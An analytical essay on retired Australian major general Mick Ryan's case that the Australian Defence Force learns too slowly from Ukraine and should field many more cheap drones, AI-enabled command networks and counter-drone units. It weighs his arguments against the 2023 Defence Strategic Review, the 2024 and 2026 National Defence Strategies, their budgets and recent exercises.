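# Mick Ryan on AI, Uncrewed Systems and AUKUS in Australian Defence

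## Mick Ryan and the Australian defence policy he writes about

Mick Ryan is a retired Australian Army major general who writes about how technology changes war. His main claim about Australia is that the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which comprises the navy, army and air force, learns too slowly from modern wars and buys too few cheap uncrewed systems. An uncrewed system, or drone, is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard. Ryan argued this at length in June 2026 in the Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, writing that the ADF has few drones and no armed ones in useful numbers, and that its planners still prefer a handful of expensive aircraft built overseas. In *We Need to Do Better*, Ryan (2026) added in August that Defence now accepts that drones are useful but buys complex ones in quantities too small to give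 the ADF mass, meaning enough people, weapons and equipment to keep fighting despite heavy losses.

Ryan calls military learning "adaptation", by which he means that a force learns from experience and then changes its equipment, organisation, training and ideas. The Lowy Institute paper uses a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön between single-loop learning, which corrects errors inside an existing framework, and double-loop learning, which questions the framework. An army that watches footage from Ukraine and buys a better surveillance drone has done single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would require it to ask whether it should still build its brigades around armoured vehicles. Ryan thinks armed forces are good at single-loop learning but resist double-loop learning, which is why he blames Australia's position on culture and leadership rather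 than a lack of money or information. His claims about culture are harder to check than those about equipment, because outsiders can count drones and drone units but can only infer an organisation's culture from what it does.

### Career, early writing on AI, and commercial interests

Ryan spent 35 years in the Army and commanded at every level from troop to brigade. In 2018 he was commander of the Australian Defence College, which educates the ADF's officers, and the hosts of CNA's American podcast *AI with AI* introduced him by that title. He now criticises how the ADF teaches and promotes its officers, a system he helped to run. According to his Lowy Institute profile, *Major General (Ret'd) Mick Ryan AM*, he retired on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He has therefore followed that war as a writer rather than a serving commander.

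He has published three books since then. *War Transformed* appeared in the month he retired. *White Sun War* (2023) is a novel about a war over Taiwan, and *The War for Ukraine* (2024) covers strategy and adaptation in that conflict. He is the first senior fellow for military studies at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, and an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The books' dates come from his CSIS biography.

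His interest in AI predates these posts. *Building a Future* (2017), which he published in The Strategy Bridge in December 2017 while still in uniform, gives seven reasons for armed forces to combine people with robots and AI. The first matters most for a country of Australia's size: machines might let a nation with a small, ageing or shrinking population field far more mass than it otherwise could, though he called this speculative. Another was that cheap drones could overwhelm costly equipment. He put a good quadcopter at about $1,000 and suggested that a million of them could be bought for the price of one high-end helicopter. A million would cost $1 billion, and he had just priced helicopters in the millions. His figures still show that one helicopter costs as much as a large number of drones, but far fewer than a million.

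In his April 2018 study *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*, Ryan (2018) forecast that ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. If a small drone counts as a robot, that was far too low, because by his own later account Ukraine had built 100,000 interceptor drones by early 2026. In *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), published by Defense One the same month, he expected AI to help commanders who had more sensor data than they could read. He also expected some military functions to exceed human understanding, so that forces would have to hand them to machines. He left open who, or what, should decide that a robot may kill, and he warned that a soldier in charge of several robots at once could be overloaded in combat. These forecasts predate the war in Ukraine and today's AI models and are best read as history,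 but they show that he held the core of his present view as a serving officer.

Ryan now advises companies that could profit if governments took his advice. The Australian Army Research Centre's biography page, *Mick Ryan*, lists the American drone maker Skydio, the Australian defence venture capital company Beaten Zone, the defence information company Janes, the Useful Fiction company and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group. Ryan discloses at the end of the Lowy version of his August article that he consults for defence and security companies, including Skydio. Readers have good reason to look for independent support when he recommends how many drones Australia should buy and how quickly. These ties do not refute his arguments, however, as much of his evidence is public and he was writing about cheap drones in 2017. His call for drones made in Australia would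 not obviously help an American manufacturer, though it might well suit an Australian defence investor.

### Remote control and autonomy

Official documents and newspapers often use "drone", "uncrewed" and "autonomous" interchangeably. The American analyst Paul Scharre explained the difference in a 2017 briefing, *Ground Robotics*. Taking the person out of a vehicle lets a commander accept more risk with it, and can make it faster or give it more endurance. But without a person on board, he wrote, the vehicle needs either a communications link to a remote human controller or onboard automation.

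A person steers a remotely controlled system from elsewhere, so an enemy who jams the signal may stop it. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out part of a task without a person directing each step. It comes in degrees. For example, a pilot may fly a drone to the target area and let software control the last few hundred metres. The ADF is buying both remotely controlled and autonomous systems. Its MQ-4C Triton, a large maritime surveillance aircraft, is remotely piloted. The Ghost Shark, an underwater vehicle, has to be autonomous because radio signals barely penetrate seawater.

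### From the 2023 review to the 2026 strategy

Ryan criticises three documents, each of which builds on the one before. The first is the Defence Strategic Review (DSR). In August 2022 Anthony Albanese's government asked Stephen Smith, a former defence minister, and Angus Houston, a former chief of the ADF, to work out which military capabilities Australia should prioritise over the following decade. They reported in February 2023, and the government released a public version on 24 April. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Review 2023* (2023), Smith and Houston judged that the United States no longer led the Indo-Pacific unchallenged. The government agreed that the ADF was "not fully fit for purpose". It accepted priorities that included nuclear-powered submarines, longer-range missiles, stronger northern bases and faster adoption of new technology.

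These choices reflected a move from a "balanced" force, able to respond to many contingencies but optimised for none, to a "focused" one built for the gravest military risks. The Army had the most to lose, because Smith and Houston expected it to fight along coasts and among islands and so wanted more landing craft and long-range missiles and fewer heavy vehicles. The planned purchase of infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into close combat under armour, fell from 450 to 129. That figure comes from Andrew Hastie, then the opposition's defence spokesman and a critic of the cut, as quoted in the Australian Parliamentary Library's *The Defence strategic review’s vision for the Australian Army*. In exchange, the maximum range of the Army's weapons was to grow from about 30 kilometres to 300 and eventually about 500.

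The academic John Blaxland asked why the government would cut any program at all if the threat was nearly existential. The Library's analyst was concerned that Australia has only one army, whereas the United States Marine Corps, which had made similar cuts, has a large army behind it that can still fight a conventional land war.

Smith and Houston also recommended a new National Defence Strategy (NDS) every two years, to replace occasional white papers. The first, released in 2024, made what the government calls the Strategy of Denial the cornerstone of planning. Its central idea is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026), a paper from the Perth USAsia Centre think tank, highlights another important feature of the 2024 document, the pursuit of "minimum viable" capabilities, which means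 fielding a usable version early instead of waiting for a perfect one. The Integrated Investment Program, the ten-year equipment and spending plan that goes with each strategy, set aside $330 billion for the decade to 2033–34. (All sums here are in Australian dollars, apart from Ryan's 2017 drone prices.) Ryan complains that the 2024 strategy's drafters largely ignored Ukraine.

Defence Minister Richard Marles released the second NDS on 16 April 2026. Perth USAsia Centre analysts found that it kept the first strategy's chapter titles and eleven investment priorities, and often its wording. The changes are in emphasis and spending. The government now puts more weight on self-reliance, which the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) defines as the ability to use and sustain military power even when help from allies is limited. It wants local industry to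 be able to expand production when a conflict starts. It is also spending more on uncrewed systems, missile defence and long-range weapons, citing lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East. In July 2027, it will merge three purchasing groups into a single Defence Delivery Agency, hoping to buy equipment faster.

### AUKUS

The largest item in the plan comes from AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Pillar I is to give Australia nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), American and British submarines will begin rotating through a base in Western Australia as early as 2027. Australia will then acquire three American Virginia class boats from the early 2030s, with an option to seek two more, and the first submarine built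 in Australia should reach the Navy in the early 2040s. Ryan thinks that is too late to deter China. Pillar II covers joint work on undersea warfare, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, quantum technologies, cyber, and AI and autonomy. In 2025, for example, the partners put shared AI models into autonomous systems that carried out surveillance and simulated strikes, with a person involved in the decisions.

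### What the 2026 plan spends

Defence is to receive $887 billion over the ten years to 2035–36. The yearly figures in the budget factsheet from the Australian Department of Defence (2026) rise from $63.4 billion to $112.1 billion and add up to this total. About $425 billion of the total pays for the Integrated Investment Program. The $53 billion that appears in many announcements is only the increase over the decade, and $14 billion of that is due in the first four years.

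| Planned over the decade to 2035–36 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All defence funding | $887 billion |
| Integrated Investment Program | about $425 billion |
| Nuclear-powered submarines and related infrastructure | $71–96 billion |
| Autonomous and uncrewed systems | $12–15 billion |
| Smaller uncrewed systems (part of the line above) | $2.2–3.1 billion |
| Counter-drone systems | up to $7 billion |

The Australian Department of Defence splits the figure for uncrewed systems into up to $8.1 billion for the air, $4.5 billion for the sea and $2.4 billion for land. The larger figure of $22 billion, which ministers used in the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026), includes the systems for shooting drones down. Spending has grown since July 2025, when the government was promising "more than $10 billion" for drones over a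 decade. Uncrewed systems still take about 3 per cent of the investment program, compared with between 17 and 23 per cent for nuclear-powered submarines.

The smallest figure, the government's estimate for smaller uncrewed systems, is the most telling for Ryan's argument. Michelle Grattan reported the estimate in Open Forum's *Send in the drones*, and it comes to well under 1 per cent of the program. That fits his description of a force that prefers a few costly machines. The Perth USAsia Centre analysts are friendlier to the strategy than Ryan is and welcome the new money for cheap systems, but they also expect the spending to keep favouring small numbers of high-value ones.

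The amount of new money in the near term is disputed. The government projects that defence spending will reach about 3 per cent of GDP by 2033–34, but it now uses NATO's method of counting. That change alone lifts the current figure by about a third, to 2.8 per cent, according to Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s 2026 National Defence Strategy*. Australian Defence Magazine's *2026 defence budget released* puts spending on the older measure at 2.13 per cent of GDP in 2025–26 and 2.02 per cent in 2026–27. The drop is partly due to the government having brought forward payments for the submarine program.

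Neither of two analyses found the promised $14 billion over four years in the Defence budget. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s Defence budget 2026-27* compared the budget for those years with the funding planned just before the strategy came out and found a decrease of $1.2 billion. The Perth USAsia Centre used the 2024 strategy as its baseline and found an increase of less than 0.4 per cent. Part of the gap is probably because the government's $14 billion includes private financing and the proceeds of selling Defence land, neither of which is ordinary budget funding. On either comparison, most of the growth in the 2026 plan comes after 2030.

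## What Ryan says Australia's defence strategies leave out

Ryan approved of much of the DSR in an article for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. ANZDD (2023) reposted it as *Crucial details are MIA from the Defence Strategic Review* two days after the review came out. Ryan hoped Defence would work as quickly as Smith and Houston had. He liked the clearer statement of the ADF's five main missions, the end of occasional white papers, and the calls for longer-range weapons and better air and missile defence. He also welcomed the return of military personnel policy from public servants to the Chief of the Defence Force.

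One of Ryan's five criticisms was that the review described threats in general terms. It said little about China, although the United States and Japan had been specific in the public versions of their 2022 strategies, and it drew no lessons from the war in Ukraine, which had begun 14 months earlier. He thought the government could not explain the cost of rearming to Australians without being franker about the danger.

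He also objected that the review discussed deterrence without naming anyone to deter. Deterrence by denial works by changing an adversary's estimate of its own risks, so planners have to know who that adversary is. This criticism applies better to the public debate than to the planning, because the government released only a public version of the review and the full text may be blunter.

Ryan also assessed the review using the military division of a battle into deep (long-range strike), close (short-range fighting) and rear (the supply and support that keeps both going). He thought it covered long-range strike properly but gave only half a page to logistics and very little space to close combat, apart from light forces for coasts and islands. Close combat mattered to him because deterrence can fail, as it did in Ukraine, and the ADF would then have to fight. He also found the treatment of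 people thin, with a page and a half on recruiting, training and retention and nothing on how large the future force should be.

### The missing command network

His remaining criticism concerned the "integrated force", the review's term for an ADF whose services fight as one. Ryan supported the aim but said the review left out the two things that would achieve it: better development of officers who can command across the services, and a secure, AI-enabled digital command network linking every part of the force. The review does have a section on command, control and communications, but Ryan wanted it to commit to a particular kind of network.

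He did not explain in the article how the network would work, but an example shows the general idea. Suppose a Triton aircraft detects an unidentified ship, and a satellite and a coastal radar each pick up something nearby. Without a common network, each report goes up its own chain of command and staff officers match them by hand. On a shared network, software combines the reports into a single track, estimates what the ship is, and lists the aircraft, vessels and missile batteries that could reach it. A commander decides whether to attack and with what. The network sends the target's position to the chosen unit, and the sensors then report whether the weapon hit. AI helps because, as Ryan wrote in 2018, commanders have more sensor data than they can read. The network has to be secure because an enemy who got into it could plant false targets or cut units off from one another.

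The American military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir with the Pentagon, already does much of this. It merges intelligence from drones, satellites, radar and other sources and offers commanders a choice of targets. In his June 2026 paper for the Lowy Institute, Ryan admires how fast it improved, with more than 50 rounds of changes in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine. But Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* notes that American forces reportedly used Maven to work at a very fast tempo in the 2026 campaign against Iran, which added to a debate about whether people can still supervise such systems effectively. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it.

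In the same Lowy paper, Ryan says AI should inform human judgement, not replace it. Defence takes a similar position. In a podcast introduced by Veñegas (2026) in *From hardware to algorithms*, its chief data officer and AI strategist discuss how autonomy changes decisions while commanders remain accountable for the results. But holding commanders accountable for a strike does not settle whether a commander with a few seconds to approve a machine's suggestion has really made a decision. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, ask whether human operators can remain "something more than morally inert actioning devices". Ryan acknowledges that targeting raises the most serious ethical debate about military AI, but the Lowy paper then turns to AI as an aid to learning.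 He should address the question more fully, because he wants the ADF to act faster and speed makes human judgement hard to preserve.

### From approval in 2024 to a call for adaptation

In *Warfare changes, so does Australian strategy*, written the week after the launch of the first NDS, Ryan called denial the right choice for Australia. The alternatives, deterrence by punishment and by retaliation, both require a country to threaten its adversary's homeland, and he did not think Australia, the world's 13th-largest economy, could sensibly do that to the second-largest. Denial targets the attacking forces instead. He disputed Marles's claim that the approach was fundamentally new, quoting similar language from white papers going back to 1994. He also asked whether the plan was fast enough, whether an ADF of about 80,000 people would be big enough, and whether the ADF could recruit that many.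 He thought the NDS was only a military strategy, and that Australia needed one that covered every part of national power.

In the same article, Ryan judged that the plan's investments would let the ADF keep pace with the changing character of war, and he did not mention Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that the 2024 strategy largely ignored Ukraine. He had changed his mind by 2025, when *Translating Ukraine Lessons*, his paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, faulted the strategy for adapting too little. The paper contrasted Australia with Japan, Taiwan and the United States, which it credited with building lessons from Ukraine into their policies and purchases. A year later, Ryan was using the United States as a leading example of failure to learn. Although the war with Iran had given him new evidence by then, his ranking of Australia against its allies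 is less settled than his criticism of Australia.

In the months before the second NDS, Ryan, in *Australia's new National Defence Strategy must embrace adaptation*, argued that the most transformative feature of recent wars was perhaps neither drones nor AI. It was the new systems, supported by technology, that let armed forces learn and adapt. He asked for adaptation at three levels:

- **Tactical.** Specialists in each service should learn faster from their own operations and from allies, and turn what they learn into new doctrine, structures and training. This needs more staff to analyse operations, at a time when submarines are taking a growing share of the budget.
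- **Strategic.** The ADF should reshape itself around a mix of crewed and uncrewed systems, with new drone and counter-drone units in each service and its reserves. It should also prepare to expand through mobilisation, perhaps borrowing from Taiwan's mobilisation agency.
- **Political.** Ministers should speak more openly about threats and plan for an America that may no longer guarantee Australia's security, which would mean a heavier defence burden on the budget.

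He also wanted Defence to give up its peacetime mindset, a slow, zero-risk style of management. He thinks the ADF adopted this style from the public service and that it could not survive a future war. One of his supporting examples was the mistaken complaint that the government had released the 2024 strategy quietly on the night before Anzac Day, Australia's main day of military remembrance. Marles launched that strategy at the National Press Club on 17 April, and it was the DSR that came out on the eve of Anzac Day.

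On the podcast Technology and Security, hosted by Miah Hammond-Errey, Ryan explained why he ranks learning above equipment. Friction is the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. He thinks AI and autonomous systems make it faster and more widespread rather than removing it, and make strategic mistakes more damaging. A force that bought such systems without learning how to use them could get into trouble sooner. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a speech at the Australian National University, Ryan also proposed "counter-adaptation", which means using AI to understand how an enemy learns and then interfere with that learning. He had in mind the exchange of battlefield lessons among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

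### The June 2026 analysis

The Lowy Institute paper is Ryan's fullest attempt to explain why armed forces fail to learn. It combines research on organisations with two case studies that describe what Ukraine did in public view and how Western forces responded. The paper does not measure learning or score countries against each other. Because Ryan chose both cases as examples of failure, they can show that Western forces missed lessons but not how often they do so.

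Ryan draws on the research to identify several obstacles to learning from other wars. Some armed forces reward conformity and punish failure. Some look for what they already expect and stop when they find it. Others lack the humility to take a surprising war seriously, which Ryan thinks is perhaps the most fundamental obstacle. It is also hard to draw lessons at the right level of detail, because those specific enough to be useful may not apply to the next war, and those general enough to apply anywhere may be banal. Ryan accepts that Ukraine differs from the Pacific, but he objects when planners treat the difference as a reason to stop looking for lessons, and he reads the 2024 strategy as an example of this.

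Ryan's argument about defence against drones is mainly about cost. Russia sends 3,000 to 5,000 long-range attack drones at Ukraine each month. An Iranian-designed Shahed drone costs as little as US$35,000 to make, while a single Patriot interceptor missile costs over US$3 million. By late 2024 Ukraine was using small interceptor drones that cost US$1,000 to US$5,000 each. Ryan says they could stop about 70 per cent of incoming Shaheds then and more than 90 per cent by March 2026. Ukraine offered to share its methods, but the first reported Pentagon inquiry about buying the interceptors came only in March 2026. Ryan puts the delay at more than 18 months, although his own dates suggest slightly less. In the war with Iran that year, the American defense secretary had to tell Congress that US defences could not stop every Shahed. Ryan writes that the ADF has no counter-drone units of useful size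 and no published doctrine for using them.

Ryan's case on offensive operations begins with an account by Dmytro Filatov, who commands Ukraine's 1st Assault Regiment. Before any soldiers moved, 200 to 300 drones swept the area to be attacked. Once the troops advanced, artillery and large bomber drones threatened defenders who stayed in position, and small piloted drones hunted those who moved. Filatov says two battalions got 10 to 12 kilometres through Russian lines this way. Ryan concludes that drones can be the decisive part of an attack and that no Western army can yet use them like this. But the account comes from the attacking side, and one success is weak evidence of how often the method works. Ryan adds that Ukraine developed a family of long-range missiles in under three years, which he thinks would normally take Western countries a decade or more.

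Ryan also describes how AI can speed up learning. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews and has stored two million hours of it since 2022. Developers train AI models on the footage to recognise targets, study tactics and judge which weapons work. A model that learns to recognise targets serves both learning and targeting, although Ryan insists that OCHI is only for learning. He reports that AI guidance has raised the success rate of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones from 30–50 per cent to 80 per cent. For the ADF he proposes a more modest use of AI, which would sort through public, allied and classified reports on recent wars, pick out relevant lessons and help turn them into recommendations on equipment and doctrine.

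Ryan's five recommendations cover culture, promotion, AI, drones and purchasing. The ADF would report to the government every year on how war is changing and how it should respond, and ministers would take part in war-management exercises. Promotion boards would look for "ratcatchers", the historian Andrew Gordon's name for restless officers who challenge assumptions, rather than the rule-following "regulators" the present system favours. The ADF would adopt AI for learning. Each service and its reserves would get drone and counter-drone units with large numbers of cheap systems, and tax incentives would encourage Australian production. For urgent needs, Defence would accept more technical risk to get equipment sooner. Ryan's model is Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that brings together manufacturers, purchasing officials and soldiers at the front.

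The paper's weakest claim is that the deficit is not a problem of resources. Ryan himself reports that governments cut major armed drone programs, that cost-cutting in the Army left less money for innovation, and that inflation has reduced the defence dollar's purchasing power by more than seven per cent since 2020. Money was short, although culture may explain why drones lost out.

### How far the 2026 strategy answers him

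Ryan found no lessons from the war in Ukraine in the 2023 DSR, but geomastery, in the Substack commentary *Misreading the Map*, counts more than a dozen references to Ukrainian experience in the 2026 NDS, on subjects including drones, munitions stockpiles and AI-enabled targeting. The Australian Department of Defence also lists advances in AI and autonomous systems among the features of Australia's strategic environment. Marles now talks rather like Ryan, saying in AAP's *Drones, lasers, AI on wishlist for evolving battlefield* that countries able to innovate and adopt technology faster would have an advantage in making decisions.

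In his June paper, Ryan says the new strategy partly made up for the neglect of Ukraine but that planners still see uncrewed systems much as they did before the war. In August he added that Defence had begun formally studying Ukraine's lessons only in the past year. Defence Connect reports that the strategy drew on the work of an ADF analysis team sent to Ukraine, which is some evidence that Defence is trying to learn. Ryan's narrower complaint may still hold. Australian soldiers learn a good deal about drone warfare from the Ukrainian recruits they train in Britain, and he says the ADF has no systematic way of using that knowledge.

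Other specialists are more generous about the 2026 strategy. Writing in Defence Connect, the retired air marshal John Harvey called it "materially stronger" than its predecessor, with a better grasp of preparedness and mobilisation, though he thought it still did too little about near-term deterrence. In the Sydney Morning Herald's *This is a big step forward on defence for Australia* (2026), Rory Medcalf of the Australian National University called it a big step forward that came late, and noted that its one paragraph on civil preparedness was about things yet to happen. A stable strategy makes long programs easier to complete, and the Perth USAsia Centre analysts treated the continuity between the two strategies as a strength. Richard Gray of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took largely the same view in The Strategist's *Views from ASPI analysts*.

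Shoebridge (2026), in *The 2026 National Defence Strategy & investment plan*, saw the same continuity as a failure to notice that the world had changed. He found one page on the American alliance and no mention of the Trump administration, which supports Ryan's call for political adaptation more directly than anything about drones does. geomastery, in *What is a peripheral middle power to do?*, shares Ryan's concerns about the shape of the force and adds one he has stressed less, the absence of AI governance. geomastery worries that officers will defer to algorithms and that control over military decisions will pass to whoever designs the software, often a private company. On this reading, the strategy does not explain how commanders will stay accountable, even if Defence officials promise that they will.

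The best reply to Ryan comes from The Strategist. *With rigour and regularity, Australia's strategy process is just right* argues that a new strategy every two years gives the government a regular chance to absorb technical change and lessons from current wars, which irregular white papers did not. But by Ryan's figures, Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily and change tactics every week or two, and no national strategy could keep up with that. The faster learning has to happen inside the ADF between editions, and outsiders have little means of checking whether it does. The US Congress has required the US military to report regularly on what it is learning from Ukraine. Australia has no such law, and the annual report that Ryan proposes would partly fill that gap, especially if the government published it.

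## Ryan's case for more uncrewed systems in the Australian force

Ryan's case for more drones depends on showing which Ukrainian methods would still make sense in the Pacific. *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre in 2025, sets out his way of identifying them.

### Four filters for Ukraine's lessons

Ryan starts with ten lessons drawn from open sources. Three bear directly on drones: uncrewed systems have spread across the whole battlefield, long-range strike has become cheap, and armies now combine commercial and military sensors. The other seven concern mobilisation, the quality of soldiers, propaganda, allies, adaptation, surprise and leadership. He then applies four "filters", the main ways the Pacific differs from eastern Europe: distance; terrain, vegetation and weather; politics and culture; and the capability of likely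 adversaries. For each filter he asks which lessons it changes most, and how. The value of good leadership hardly changes, while the lessons on drones need considerable reworking.

When Ryan wrote, Ukraine was making about 4 million drones a year, of which only about 30,000 (0.75 per cent) were long-range. That mix suits Ukraine, where the armies face each other along a continuous front of about 1,200 kilometres and crews can find plenty of targets nearby. In the Pacific, Hawaii and Guam are about 6,400 kilometres apart, with mostly open ocean between them. Ryan expects drones to crowd some places, such as the Taiwan Strait, with long gaps between those places.

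Forests and weather also make small drones less effective. Vegetation covers nearly 17 per cent of Ukraine by Ryan's figures, while forest covers 60 per cent of Taiwan, 63 per cent of the Philippines and 88 per cent of Papua New Guinea. Leaves hide soldiers from a drone's camera, although radar and laser sensors can penetrate some of the canopy. Humidity and rain weaken the radio links that pilots depend on. Heat is likely to drain and age batteries faster, so crews would need more spares, delivered over longer supply lines. Ryan concludes that Pacific forces need a much larger share of long-range drones, in the air and at sea, and factories to make them, though he does not specify the share. One way to extend the range of small drones is a "mothership", a large drone that carries them most of the way. Ukraine used one in May 2025 to attack targets several hundred kilometres inside Russia.

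Ukraine relies on satellites owned by its partners, which Russia has not attacked. The adversary filter matters here because Ryan expects China to attack American and allied satellites in a war. Long-range drones could then lose their link to a pilot, so a force that wants more range will probably need more autonomy too.

Ryan's four filters are a sensible checklist, but he has no rule for how far each should discount a lesson, so another analyst could use them and keep fewer of the ten. His conclusion about range also partly supports the planners he criticises, because long-range drones cost more and the same money buys fewer of them, though the Shahed shows that they can still be cheap. Quantity still matters. In August 2026 the Australian Army Research Centre published newer figures showing that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. At that rate a stockpile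 of 10,000 would last about a day and a half. An Australian force would be far smaller and would use fewer, but the figure explains why Ryan cares as much about production as about stockpiles.

### Balance, procurement and air-safety rules

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with short-range drones launched from inside Russia. Within days, Ryan called for a "balanced force" in the Lowy Institute's *Ukrainian drone strikes show up Australia’s out-of-date defences*. He meant a balance between crewed and uncrewed systems, and between expensive and cheap ones, which differed from the kind of balanced force that the 2023 review had rejected. Australia cannot quickly replace a costly aircraft or ship lost in battle, but its factories could keep producing drones during a long war.

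People outside Ryan's campaign make the same case. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) starts from the premise that the ADF needs more mass to deter by denial. More crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles would cost too much, and Australia has a small workforce to crew them. Autonomous systems can add mass faster and more cheaply. The workforce argument may be the better one for Australia, since it would hold even if drones became more expensive.

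Neither argument establishes the right mix. Writing for the Lowy Institute before the 2026 strategy, Ryan said that different environments and missions would need different balances. That is surely right, but it doesn't give the government a target or critics a standard for agreeing that the force is balanced.

Ryan blames the slow pace on what he calls Defence's "zero-risk procurement policy". He wants people lower down to have the authority to buy equipment, and wants them to choose equipment they can upgrade regularly. A year later he said that government would not tolerate failure with taxpayers' money, even failure it learned from, as Martin reported in *Ret. Army major general Mick Ryan says Ukraine drone warfare to force reckoning*. He added that soldiers should have more say in purchases and a quicker way to tell manufacturers what works.

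Buying faster is risky because a drone can be out of date within months, so a large early order might leave the force with obsolete machines. Smaller, more frequent orders would reduce that risk but make it harder for a manufacturer to justify building a factory. Lincoln Parker of the Defence Innovation Network, a group of Australian universities, told Martin that he shared Ryan's impatience but worried about supply. He said China controls about 90 per cent of the world's magnets, which drone motors need. Faster procurement would not secure that supply in a war with China.

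Ryan also complains that a dense air-safety bureaucracy stops units from flying drones and trying out ideas. An Army Reserve engineer officer described the problem more precisely in The Cove, the Army's professional development site. A unit can fly an Australian-made drone weighing under two kilograms if the commanding officer approves and the pilot has taken a course lasting less than a week. The pilot must keep the drone in sight, below 120 metres and at least 30 metres from the public. The officer thought these rules reasonable but said drones stayed on the ground because people were confused about the policy and commanders feared a breach. As a result, even a trial flight could wait weeks for approval.

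This supports Ryan's account of the result but attributes it more to commanders than to regulators. Simplifying the rules would not help much if officers still expected punishment for a mistake. The rules for light drones are also of little use for some of the training Ryan wants, because a soldier attacking a target many kilometres away cannot keep the drone in sight and would need some other approval.

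### The exercise in Germany

Ryan's August 2026 article, *We Need to Do Better*, centres on a training exercise called Combined Resolve, held at Hohenfels in Bavaria that April and May. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Euromaidan Press summarised in *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*. About 3,500 American personnel, mostly from one armoured brigade, tried to seize a position. Nemesis, a regiment of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, helped the defenders. Reconnaissance drones spotted the dust from heavy vehicles. Other crews then struck with drones that drop explosives and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using the drone's camera. American officials said the Ukrainians "eliminated" the brigade. It lost vehicles so quickly that the organisers had to bring them back as new units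 to keep the exercise going.

Captain Allan Watson, who commanded an American company there, disputed parts of this in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. His company spent its first days defending, not attacking. It entered a training area of 14 by 27 kilometres through a single gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead and without the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. Within hours his soldiers spread out and hid their Bradley fighting vehicles under trees. Later they drove through steep, wooded gullies instead of along the roads Nemesis was watching. The drones still found them, but Watson says the other side needed troops on the ground to exploit what the drones found. When his soldiers went after the drone crews, the drones overhead disappeared. He lost tanks and Bradleys but still thought armour was useful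 afterwards.

Watson had his company's reputation to defend, but he and the Journal agree on the main point, that Ukrainian crews easily found and hit American vehicles. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026) also reports that the Americans improved at camouflage, dispersal and electronic warfare over the two weeks. Halfway through, the Ukrainians changed sides and taught the Americans to attack with drones.

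Several Western armies have shown the same weakness in other exercises. Ukrainian drone teams beat NATO troops at a Baltic exercise in May 2025. In May 2026, a team of 15 did much the same at Aurora 26, a Swedish-led exercise with forces from 12 countries, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*.

Ryan thinks Australia would probably meet the same fate in the Pacific unless the Army changes quickly, but that is much less certain. Nobody at Hohenfels had to cross an ocean, fly in tropical rain or operate from a ship. The training area was small enough for short-range drones to cover, a condition that Ryan's own 2025 paper says will often be missing. Watson's use of trees fits what that paper says about vegetation, and suggests that jungle might protect Australian soldiers as well as their enemies. The Ukrainian crews had also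 been at war for more than four years, while China has not fought a large war since 1979. But China could build drones in numbers that no exercise has tried to represent.

A heavy defeat in training does not predict defeat in war. Sandboxx's *American brigade got destroyed by Ukrainian drone operators in exercise* (2026) compares Hohenfels with a 2005 exercise in which a Swedish diesel submarine did very well against an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. Armies invite strong opponents so that they can lose without real casualties. Hohenfels is good evidence that troops need to practise against expert drone crews, so Ryan's call for such practice is well supported.

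The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about tanks. Some American officers think drones dominate there only because the front hardly moves, while Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, believes drones stopped it moving. A paper on drone myths from the Australian Army Research Centre takes a middle position. It argues that armies now suffer heavier losses when they manoeuvre because of drones, but still have to do it, so Australia should keep its armoured formations and learn to blind the enemy's sensors long enough to move. Ryan could accept most of this, since he wants Australia to change the mix of crewed and uncrewed systems and has never asked it to scrap the crewed ones.

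### Ryan's plan for the Army, and the bases behind it

Ryan wants every soldier to learn to use drones and defend against them, with tests as strict as those for handling a weapon. Exercises would assume that the enemy is always watching from above and that units will take losses. He would then add drone units at three levels:

- **Battalions and similar units** would get drone platoons, and eventually companies, for attack, defence, reconnaissance, supply and evacuating the wounded.
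- **Brigades** would each have a drone unit to look and strike further behind the enemy's front, and to counter enemy drones.
- **The Army as a whole** would turn one of its reserve brigades into an "autonomous warfare brigade". It would raise and train drone forces, work with industry, spread lessons and carry out long-range strikes.

The model for the autonomous warfare brigade is Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate service that handles drone operations, doctrine, training and links with industry. Reservists would be useful because some of them build software or electronics for a living, but they have few training days. The reserve engineer officer who wrote in The Cove also found that approval delays of a few weeks could end a drone project. The brigade would need much quicker approvals, and probably a core of full-time staff, to do everything Ryan proposes.

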